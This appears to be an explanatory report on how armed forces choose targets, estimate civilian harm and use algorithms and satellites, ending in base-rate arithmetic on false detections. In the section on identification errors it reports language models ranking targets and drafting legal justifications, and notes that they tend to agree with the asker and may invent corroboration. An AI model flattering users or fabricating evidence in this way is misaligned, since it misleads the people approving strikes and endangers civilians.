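# Civilian-harm safeguards and human oversight in algorithmic targeting and space systems

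## How an attack is decided, and where algorithms and satellites come in

Targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack, picks a weapon and checks the result. In algorithmic targeting, software does part of that work, such as searching images and intercepted signals for possible targets, estimating how many civilians a bomb would kill, or recommending which strike to make first. Most of these programs advise a person, but some weapons select and hit targets without an operator choosing each one. Both kinds of system rely on satellites to photograph the ground, provide weapons with their position and relay orders, so an enemy may want to attack the satellites. Civilian-harm safeguards are the rules, procedures and technical limits meant to protect people who live near a target. One such safeguard is human oversight, which means that a person understands what the system is doing and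 can correct or stop it.

### A planned strike

Suppose an enemy keeps missiles in a warehouse at the edge of a town. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for operations involving several services, sets out six phases from the first suspicion about the warehouse to the report on the damage. NATO uses a very similar cycle. The phases overlap in practice, and staff often go back a step.

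The process begins with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the forces in the operation. Based on guidance from the president and the secretary of defense, the commander sets the objectives, the priority types of target, the criteria for identifying them and the decisions that subordinates may make alone. If one objective is to destroy the enemy's missiles, a warehouse suspected of holding them becomes a potential target.

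In the second phase, intelligence analysts and targeting specialists open an electronic folder on the building. They work out what it does for the enemy, how quickly the enemy could replace it and which part of it a weapon would have to hit. The commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the building if staff could easily mistake it for something else or if civilians may use it too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would leave the agencies less time for the risky ones. If the agencies express doubts about a target, the commander is not bound by them.

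A validation board then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of armed conflict (the rules on conduct in war) and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when forces may fire. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The joint force commander remains responsible for validation. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places.

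In the third phase, weapons specialists calculate which munition would destroy the warehouse. Trained staff follow a separate staged procedure to estimate the collateral damage from each option, meaning the incidental death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian property. The estimate helps determine who decides on the attack. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for that theatre of war, the case goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the decision may not rest on a formula or a casualty figure alone.

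The commander's decision comes in the fourth phase. The air component usually drafts a ranked list from everyone's nominations, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes it. Planners assign aircraft and munitions, and the component issues the order. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and forces for legality and advises the commander, who makes the decision.

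In the fifth phase, the unit that receives the order plans the mission and carries it out. By then the folder may be days or weeks old. Someone has to confirm that the warehouse still matters, that the coordinates are right and that the building in the sights is the one in the folder. US forces call this last check positive identification. In the law and policy journal Just Security, people who served in such operations give the usual standard as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military objective. If it becomes apparent on the way that the target no longer qualifies, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

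In the last phase, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the munition worked as expected, and what happened to civilians and their property. They may recommend a second strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude other indirect effects, such as the later cost of rebuilding, from this phase.

Quite a few people get a chance to stop the strike on the warehouse, but the later ones work largely from a folder that the earlier ones built, so the process gives less protection than the number of people suggests.

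### A target found minutes earlier

Suppose a drone crew spots a missile launcher driving out of a barn that nobody had listed. Responding to it is called dynamic targeting, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide into six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The crew detects the vehicle, fixes its identity and position, and keeps it in view. Most of the safeguards are in the "target" step, when staff validate the vehicle as a lawful target, check the restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The strike follows, and then a first assessment of the damage.

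The same general standards apply to a fleeting target as to the warehouse, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know it in less detail before the strike. The joint force commander sets priorities and an acceptable level of risk in advance, and the manual favours passing the decision down to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly the whole sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

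For a few targets, the commander may accept more danger to civilians in order to attack faster. The manual's example is a vessel approaching the force with weapons of mass destruction. Only the joint force commander can put a target in this class.

The practitioners writing in Just Security describe procedures that partly make up for the lack of time. If a drone loses sight of a person whom its crew has identified as an enemy fighter, the crew has to identify the person again before anyone fires. When a full damage estimate is impossible, pilots, drone operators or controllers on the ground make a rougher one. The practitioners acknowledge that civilians are at greatest risk when there is least time to deliberate. They also caution that most of these procedures grew out of counter-insurgency, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, who could attack at scale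 and degrade the information used for the estimates.

### The three rules

The same law applies whether the staff have a month or four minutes. Its main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on the conduct of war and the protection of its victims. States adopted it on 8 June 1977, and it came into force on 7 December 1978. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, gives both dates in its official edition, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

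Distinction comes first (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Attackers may aim at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. They may not aim at other civilians or at civilian objects, or fire without aiming at a specific military target. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A school can meet that test while troops are in it and stop meeting it when they leave. The launcher meets it easily, but the barn does so only if the enemy is still using it or intends to.

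The second rule concerns precautions in attack (Article 57). *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) describes it as a duty of constant care to spare civilians and a duty to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. Attackers must do what they feasibly can to verify the target. They must also consider other weapons, tactics and targets that would achieve the same effect with less harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. What counts as feasible depends on the situation. A second drone could watch the road by the warehouse for passers-by, but a commander who needs it elsewhere may reasonably say it is not available.

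Proportionality applies to the harm that remains after those precautions. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, taken together, would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, so the number of people a strike actually kills does not by itself determine whether it was lawful. Civilians whom the enemy uses as human shields still count as civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

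Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so two honest commanders could disagree about the warehouse. An article in Just Security calls the judgement highly subjective and argues that the duty to take precautions therefore protects civilians more on an actual battlefield than this weighing does. That seems right in practice, because it is easier to determine whether anyone checked the road than whether nine deaths were too many.

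Several states that matter here never joined the treaty. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. All three rules still bind these states as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that state practice establishes the proportionality rule as custom in wars between states and in internal conflicts, and they reach a similar conclusion on precautions. The ICRC likewise describes the rules on the conduct of hostilities as existing in both the Protocol and custom.

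Customary law does not settle every detail. States and lawyers still argue over whether attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's capacity to make war as military objectives, a category the treaty's definition does not mention.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Computers have helped with targeting for decades. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed targeting automation as "decision support technology" and described staff using it to search databases for targets, pair weapons with them and update records after a strike. They also warned against relying on automation for expertise. For example, they said, an automatic weather feed could lead someone to approve a risky strike based on expired data.

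An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets, estimates or actions to a person who decides. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, is a current example. It combines satellite and drone imagery with other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. The ICRC commissioned a report on such systems, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In its observations on the report, the ICRC distinguishes descriptive systems from prescriptive ones. A descriptive system might label a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one might give 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank and recommend long-range artillery.

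Older systems apply rules that people wrote, and give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems build their own model from examples, which lets them handle messier problems but makes their answers harder to predict or explain. Militaries want them largely for speed. According to some estimates Holland Michel cites, a search and analysis that took hours could take minutes. A planned strike could then move at roughly the pace of the strike on the launcher.

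An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives on the source. The people who launch it choose the area, the time and the type of signal, but not the particular radar.

Three phrases describe a person's role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, as when an officer reviews a target that Maven has marked. With a human on the loop, the machine can fire by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. Some ships' defensive guns work this way against incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the engagement after the weapon is activated, as with the Harpy in its autonomous mode. A weapon with a human on the loop still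 counts as autonomous because it fires unless someone stops it.

These labels are useful for sorting machines but rather poor for judging safety, because an officer with ten seconds and a confidence score is in the loop, as is one with an hour, the raw video and a lawyer in the room. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet the duty to assess the available information. It also reports Holland Michel's worry that a system which merges many analytical steps into one recommendation may leave the person able only to accept or refuse it, even though the system is still formally decision support. Definitions differ on how much understanding, time and power a person needs for control to be "meaningful".

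### Satellites as suppliers, machines and targets

Space systems are involved in almost every phase of the warehouse case. Earth-observation satellites supply images for planning the attack and assessing the damage afterwards. Positioning satellites guide many of the bombs, including those fitted with the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a precision weapon. Communications satellites can link a drone to a crew on another continent. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also buys imagery from private firms, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

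Some satellites also steer themselves out of the way when software predicts a conjunction, a close approach to another object in orbit, without anyone on the ground approving each manoeuvre. Because satellites are so useful in war, they can become targets of counterspace weapons, which destroy, damage, jam or hack space systems. A commercial satellite that passes images or orders to an army may become a military objective through that use, like the school with troops in it. If it also carries a hospital's calls, the attacker has to weigh the civilian loss, as with a power station that serves both a base and a town. Debris from a destroyed satellite can also hit other satellites whose owners have no part in the war.

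The warehouse, the launcher and the satellite therefore raise the same three questions. What limits the harm to civilians once someone has decided to attack? Why do machine errors call for human oversight, when people under pressure make many errors too? And what ensures that the person who approves a strike, or watches a machine carry one out, can stop a wrong one?

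## How expected civilian harm is estimated before a strike

Before anyone approves a strike, an analyst must estimate the harm it would do to people nearby, a process armed forces call collateral damage estimation. The analyst draws a danger zone around the aim point and looks for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If there are any, the analyst helps change the plan of attack so that the zone no longer includes them. If that fails, the analyst estimates how many people the strike would kill or injure.

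Three public official documents describe the procedure. The fullest is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US forces. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), describes the French armed forces' version. The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) covers operations led by the European Union. The three agree on almost everything, partly because the European texts follow the American and NATO method. US forces have since moved to a newer, classified edition, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, so some of the published details may be out of date.

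### The no-strike list

The analyst first needs to know which protected places are near the warehouse, and the no-strike list is the main record of them. In the US system, intelligence agencies, allies and civilian departments propose entries, and the regional commander approves the list. A good entry gives the building's outline and function and, if known, how many people work there and when. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected sites into a more sensitive category, which includes cemeteries, and a less sensitive one, which includes civilian power lines.

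Any list of protected buildings is bound to have gaps. If planners have no target list, they survey the national capital first, then regional capitals, then other cities in order of size, so small towns come last. Software that plots protected buildings around a target also gives unreliable results if the coordinates come from satellite images with a resolution of five or ten metres. The images behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though a town that is taking in refugees can change a lot in that time. The commander can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no change in the area.

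If the enemy stores missiles in a listed school, the regional commander can approve the school as a target. Troops do not have to wait for this approval if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms the military use and time is short. A hospital keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it.

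US analysts may disregard a structure near the target only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen, a building without a roof or a dilapidated shack. The rule is sensible, but displaced families sometimes sleep in places that look uninhabitable from above.

### The danger zone and the five levels

The radius of the danger zone, which the doctrine calls the collateral effects radius, depends on the weapon. It combines how far the weapon may land from its aim point with how far its blast and fragments are dangerous. A US technical group publishes these distances, based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. The zone is a circle if there is a single aim point. If the target is a whole compound, the analyst measures the same distance outwards from its boundary.

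A person just outside the circle still faces some risk. The French defence staff sets the acceptable level, which can differ between theatres of war. CICDE gives a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of death as examples. Accepting more risk makes the circle smaller, so hearing that the circle was clear is of little use without knowing the percentage.

Uncertainty about the target's position makes the hazard zone larger. When analysts know the location only roughly, the European External Action Service tells them to treat the target as a circle whose radius is the possible error. Suppose a bomb has a hazard radius of 30 metres and the coordinates may be off by 10 metres. The total radius is then 40 metres. Because area increases with the square of the radius, the zone grows by 78%, from about 2,800 to about 5,000 square metres.

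The analyst then works through up to five levels. If the result is "low", the strike meets that level's conditions, and the officer responsible for that level may approve it. If the result is "high", the analyst moves to the next level, where planners face tighter restrictions on the weapon and, in the French system, need approval from a more senior officer.

At level 1, the French method allows any conventional weapon if there are no civilians or civilian buildings in the warehouse compound or the zone around it. At level 2, planners compare the weapon's accuracy with the size of the target, and they must use guided munitions against small and medium-sized buildings. At level 3, they choose a particular weapon and fuse. A delayed fuse lets the bomb explode inside the warehouse or underground, so walls or earth stop many of the fragments.

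At level 4, planners try their remaining options. They can change the direction of attack to send more of the blast and fragments away from a row of houses, aim at the far end of the warehouse, or use another building as a shield. Analysts also consider how strong the houses are. The European External Action Service assumes at this level that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments that they would not have in the street.

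Across these four levels, the accepted risk to civilians stays the same while the restrictions on the attack increase. At level 5, planners can no longer keep the risk that low, so the analyst estimates casualties. Some targets always need this level of analysis, including sites that could release chemical or radioactive material.

### Counting people and choosing who decides

To estimate casualties, analysts need to know how many people are likely to be in each building. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces tables of typical population densities for different countries and regions. Analysts must replace these figures if they have better intelligence. For example, if surveillance shows that a house holds more people during the day than the table indicates, analysts use the observed number, according to practitioners writing in Just Security. If analysts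 don't know how people use a tent, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to apply the density for poor rural family homes.

US policy treats voluntary human shields as taking part in the fighting, so analysts leave them out of the estimate. They do count people the enemy forced or tricked into being in the zone and people whose status is unknown. Under the US instruction, they also count civilians inside a building with both military and civilian uses. CICDE also excludes voluntary shields, but it counts a crowd that gathers to discourage an attack without blocking troops.

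The casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. The secretary of defense or the president sets it for an operation. If neither gives guidance, the regional commander sets it. A strike with an estimate above the threshold is "level 5 high" and goes through a special review for sensitive targets. In an example from Just Security, a strike that may kill two civilians needs approval from a one-star commander instead of a lower-ranking team. According to the same source, the United States later dropped the term from its doctrine but still ties approval to its tolerance for civilian casualties.

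In an example with invented numbers, the danger zone around the warehouse includes 200 square metres of flats. The density table lists one person per 100 square metres by day, when most residents are at work, and three by night. The US method also uses casualty factors that depend on the type of weapon, but for simplicity this example assumes that everyone in the affected area dies. The estimate is the area multiplied by the density, which gives two deaths by day and six by night. If a colonel may approve strikes with up to four expected deaths, the colonel's approval is enough for a strike by day.

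But the table dates from before the fighting, and families from the next town have since moved in. There are now three people per 100 square metres by day and nine by night.

| Density figure | People per 100 m² | Expected deaths | Who decides |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Old, day | 1 | 2 | Colonel |
| Old, night | 3 | 6 | General |
| Current, day | 3 | 6 | General |
| Current, night | 9 | 18 | General |

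Based on the current figure, the daytime strike should have gone to the general. The outdated figure understates the expected toll by a factor of three, so the general, who might have caught the mistake, never sees the case. If the residents had fled instead, the old figure could have delayed a strike that endangered nobody.

An estimate below the threshold does not make a strike lawful. Two deaths could be excessive if the warehouse holds a few spare parts, while six might not be if it holds missiles that the enemy is about to fire at a city. CICDE stresses that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against using the method as the only reason to delay a strike on a lawful target. In EU operations, each country that contributes forces appoints a "red card holder", who can stop that country's forces from taking part.

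### What the estimate leaves out

Estimates of civilian harm do not count passengers on a bus that turns onto the road by a targeted warehouse ten seconds before the bomb lands. CICDE excludes civilians who appear suddenly because analysts cannot predict them. The European External Action Service also excludes unknown passers-by, as well as weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and changes of tactics at the operator's discretion. A drone watching the road can reduce the danger, but the standard calculation adds no allowance for people the drone might miss.

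The method also assumes that the target has been correctly identified. The European External Action Service requires staff to confirm the target's identity beforehand, normally by at least two different means. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rewrote the first question of their method to make clear that identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job. A low estimate is not evidence that the target is military, because if intelligence staff mistake a family home for a command post, the analyst may count the neighbours but leave out the family.

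Estimation methods differ in how they treat a strike's secondary effects. For use at level 5, US specialists model clouds of toxic or radioactive material and estimate deaths from broken dams. The EU method covers only the weapon's primary effects and leaves secondary ones for separate analysis. CICDE calls for a particular effort to estimate the consequences of striking a power station that supplies a hospital, but gives no method for turning them into a casualty figure. US analysts also try to keep civilian power lines out of a weapon's reach, which helps prevent accidental damage. Predicting how many people would die if a loss of power stopped water pumps or ventilators is much harder.

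### Whether the estimates are accurate

No public study appears to have tested the estimates by comparing them with the number of civilians who died in several hundred strikes and looking for patterns in the errors. A 2010 study for the US Joint Staff called for such data, as did a 2018 study; Larry Lewis co-wrote both. According to the 2018 study, as quoted in Defense Daily, the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data".

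Lewis and his co-author noted that calibration could reveal where the method overestimated or underestimated civilian deaths. Correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to attack, while correcting underestimates could save lives. Lewis told Defense Daily that he saw a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings killed civilians whom nobody had anticipated when approving the attack. He said the work had not progressed because it had no dedicated resources and nobody was responsible for moving it forward.

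Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analyses of weapons and strikes. The 2015 instruction incorporates lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. But a force can learn from individual strikes and still not know whether strikes expected to kill two civilians usually kill two or ten. To find out, it would need reliable casualty counts, including for strikes that nobody complained about, and those are hard to get in a city the enemy controls.

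Planners did not make even an informal damage estimate before a US air strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 that killed more than 100 civilians. Two snipers on the second floor of a building were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. Planners skipped the estimate because the troops were in immediate danger and earlier observations suggested that civilians were probably not there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The bomb, which had a delayed fuse, killed the snipers and also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted, according to the US military's report. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the commander would not have approved the strike if he had known how many people were inside.

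The strike shows a weakness in the delayed fuse as a safeguard. The fuse protects the neighbours by keeping more of the blast inside the building, which helps only if no civilians are inside. The strike does not show how accurate the estimation method is, because nobody made an estimate. John Emery, who has written about the ethics of these calculations, told Defense Daily that the strike was negligent. He argued that due care required using the smallest possible munition, even if it might not destroy the target.

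### What software supplies

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) listed two authorised computer programs for use in these estimates. By 2019, US forces had to use a newer one, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, according to an Air Force document quoted in Defense Daily. Computer models help produce the hazard radii, and software can check them against the mapped positions of protected buildings.

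US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, combines algorithms with analysts' studies of how civilians move. It told Defense Daily that the method itself was a deliberate process for trained analysts, not an algorithm. As of early 2021, the Pentagon had released no information on whether the newer tool helped reduce civilian casualties.

AI decision-support systems can do more of the work of preparing the inputs. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes systems that find patterns of movement and simulate possible battles. Some of the results can be used in damage estimates. In the warehouse example, such a system might detect from recent footage that more people were using the entrance to the flats. However, if it relied on the old density table, its estimate would still be wrong, even though it was produced faster.

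Other researchers want software to assess the harm as well. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. A cyber attack on such a system has no blast radius. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2015 that they had no joint estimation method for cyber and similar operations, and that the number of network links to the next system could matter more than a thousand miles of distance.

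Maathuis and Cools's model is an ontology, a structured vocabulary that lets software draw conclusions from the facts people enter. It consists of classes of things, their attributes, the relationships between them and individual cases. The main classes cover the AI system under attack, the military operation, the method of attack and its effects. A user can record which data and software the enemy system depends on and which civilian services share them.

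Temporal metrics distinguish a brief outage from a lasting one, and spatial metrics distinguish damage in one data centre from damage that spreads across borders. Force metrics describe the type of effect, such as interrupted services, corrupted data or physical destruction. The user also enters the severity and probability of civilian harm. Maathuis and Cools spell out two rules. Under one, the software flags a risk if the attack would cause collateral damage and the target's data-quality score is 0.5 or lower. The other calls for measures to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe".

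Maathuis and Cools demonstrate the model on one imaginary case. A state plans to use malware against an AI decision-support system in an enemy command network, which shares computing infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. The enemy has labelled its data poorly, so the quality score is 0.45. The probability of civilian harm is 0.81, and the harm would be severe. Both rules apply, and the resulting suggestion is to delay the malware until someone can temporarily disconnect the civilian systems.

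One advantage is that a reviewer could trace which entries led to this advice. But Maathuis and Cools do not compare the model's predictions with the results of any actual attack, so the case only illustrates how the rules work. Someone also has to estimate the 0.81, which is the hardest part of the assessment. The cutoff is rather arbitrary, since severe harm with a probability of 0.74 would not trigger the second rule. Although the model includes military advantage, neither rule weighs it against the harm.

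### Can a computer decide what is excessive?

Even with perfect casualty estimates, software could not determine whether an attack was proportionate unless someone had first put a value on military advantage. A programmer could write a rule that allows an attack if D ≤ kA, where D is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is a score for military advantage and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage justifies. But no experiment can measure k, so whoever chooses it makes the moral and legal judgement in advance, for attacks whose circumstances they do not yet know.

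Averages can also hide differences in risk. A strike that is certain to kill two people has the same expected death toll as one with a 1% chance of killing 200. A commander might reasonably treat them differently, and the law gives no formula for doing so. The law also covers injuries and property damage, which would have to be weighed against deaths to produce a single estimate of harm.

Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, argues that numbers can distort the judgement even if a person still makes the final decision. The legal test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided, meaning one who is trained, competent and acting in good faith. That commander has to interpret ambiguous reports, the enemy's intentions and a changing situation. Dorsey objects that a casualty threshold sets a fixed benchmark for a judgement that should depend on the case. A strike with an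 estimate below the threshold may go ahead without further steps to ensure it is legal. She fears that AI systems will produce such figures faster and for more targets, until commanders approve them without scrutiny.

One mechanism she describes is anchoring, in which the first number a person hears influences later judgements too much. If software predicts two deaths, a commander who then learns about the new families in the flats may raise the figure to three or four when the evidence supports six. Commanders who follow such advice for years may also lose the ability to judge without it. These effects are plausible, but Dorsey relies on general research into automated advice and on accounts of recent wars, including reported thresholds in Gaza. She cites no experiment in which commanders assess proportionality with and without a machine's estimate. Her claim that algorithmic processing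 rules out uncertainty is also too strong, since software can report a range or a probability.

The main reply is that commanders judge better when they have better information, and Dorsey accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians. A commander who wrongly believes that a block of flats is almost empty may approve a strike that kills many civilians, even after thinking carefully and honestly. The officer who investigated the Mosul strike believed that knowing how many people were inside would have changed the decision. According to Just Security, Human Rights Watch has called the estimation method the military's best means of minimising civilian casualties. Sarah Holewinski, who directed the organisation's Washington office, also defended casualty thresholds in Defense Daily, arguing that they force a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

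The reply is convincing about the forecast, but it does not show that software can decide what harm is excessive. Someone who understands why the warehouse matters still has to make that judgment. There is little direct evidence on whether a precise-looking number helps them or makes them stop thinking. An estimate of two deaths would be safer to use if it came with a note that the density figure predates the war and that nobody has counted people on the road. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already require staff to tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind their measures to reduce harm. Without calibration, though, the staff cannot say how far their estimates usually are from the truth.

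## How target-identification errors arise and multiply

An estimate of civilian harm is only useful if the target is what the planners think it is. Targeting software can miss a real target, such as a tank, which mostly endangers the soldiers the tank later fires at. It can also wrongly flag something like a family car as a target, which endangers the people inside.

### Where the errors come from

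Some errors begin with an outdated record. A database may still list a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left and a school opened, and every program that uses the entry repeats the mistake. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 blamed outdated intelligence of this kind. A record can also become wrong within seconds. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes US troops in Afghanistan in 2001 who called in a strike with a device whose battery ran out. When the device restarted, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. No armed force seems to have published what share of its target records is out of date.

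No sensor can detect whether someone is a fighter, so software that looks for people relies on proxies, which are measurable signs that tend to go with being one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli military database, mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Lavender reportedly combines patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of home into a risk score, then ranks people for possible lethal action. But a doctor may phone fighters, and a family fleeing bombardment may move every few weeks. In a town where everyone has had to flee, a change of address does little to distinguish fighters from civilians. The error rate is also hard to measure, because someone has to establish independently who was a fighter. If the checkers use the same phone records as the software, they'll tend to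 confirm its mistakes.

Image-recognition software does worse in places that look different from its training pictures. The best-documented case is Project Maven, a US programme that began applying such software to drone video in 2017 and later produced the Maven Smart System. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on the programme, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the Americans collected more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Such errors can therefore be fixed once someone notices them, but accuracy can fall again as the war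 changes.

A large training set does not guarantee accurate target identification. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises more than 800,000 training images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would amount to less than ten hours of film and ask whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, because well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive frames of film. But variety matters more than the number of images, and a million pictures of tanks in summer might not help a system much in identifying tanks in snow.

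Enemies also try to cause errors. The ICRC warns that they can manipulate a model's inputs to produce wrong outputs, in ways operators often cannot detect, and that deceptive behaviour quickly makes training data obsolete. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result. Decoys cause the opposite error by drawing fire to places with no target, and there is no comparable public figure for how often this happens.

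Many systems attach a confidence score to each detection, which should help reviewers spot the doubtful ones. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections scored at 90% are correct. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A model calculates its confidence from the patterns it learned in training, so it can give an equally high score to a detection in a scene unlike any it was trained on.

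Large language models, which generate text by predicting likely words, can produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Manson says the language models were speeding up the steps towards a decision, not finding targets in the images. She also notes that such models tend to agree with the person asking. A model's summary might invent corroboration, for example by stating that two reports confirm missiles in a warehouse when the second report is about another building. There appears to be no public measurement of how often language models make such mistakes in targeting.

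### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The figures journalists quote most often for Maven are 60% accuracy, falling below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated them in 2026 as Maven's accuracy in identifying objects overall, and attributed them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, also cites Bloomberg, but reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. So the figures seem to describe how well an older version of Maven recognised tanks. They are at least two and a half years old and are poor evidence of how Maven performs now.

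Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began, while *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Conditions may have differed, but both figures could be true even of the same footage. If a drone films 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, it has found 80% of the vehicles. If it also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, 56% of its detections are wrong.

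There seem to be no public figures newer than those from 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in January 2023, claims on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software distinguishes objects "with high accuracy". According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has also accredited two image-analysis models, including one in Maven, under formal evaluation criteria. Accreditation is a sensible step, but outsiders need the evaluation results to judge the models.

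For civilians, the number of false detections matters more than the share of tanks the software finds. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, searching a 20-by-20-kilometre area would produce 4,000 false detections. If the area contained 100 enemy vehicles and the software found every one, about 98% of its detections would still be wrong.

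### How an accurate system can be wrong about most people it flags

The same thing happens when software looks for fighters in a population. For example, a city of 100,000 people might include 1,000 fighters, and the software might find 90% of them and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else.

If software screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, it flags 900 fighters, misses 100, and wrongly flags 990 civilians. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are not targets, is therefore 990 out of 1,890, or 52%. The software still classifies 98,910 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an overall accuracy of 98.9%, although a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

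The reason is that there are 99 civilians for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. In general, if p is the share of fighters, s the share of fighters the software finds and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then:

False discovery rate = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

The table keeps the software the same and changes only the share of fighters.

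| Fighters among 100,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | False discovery rate | Overall accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 999 | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 990 | 52.4% | 98.9% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 4,500 | 950 | 17.4% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 900 | 9.1% | 98.1% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 45,000 | 500 | 1.1% | 94.5% |

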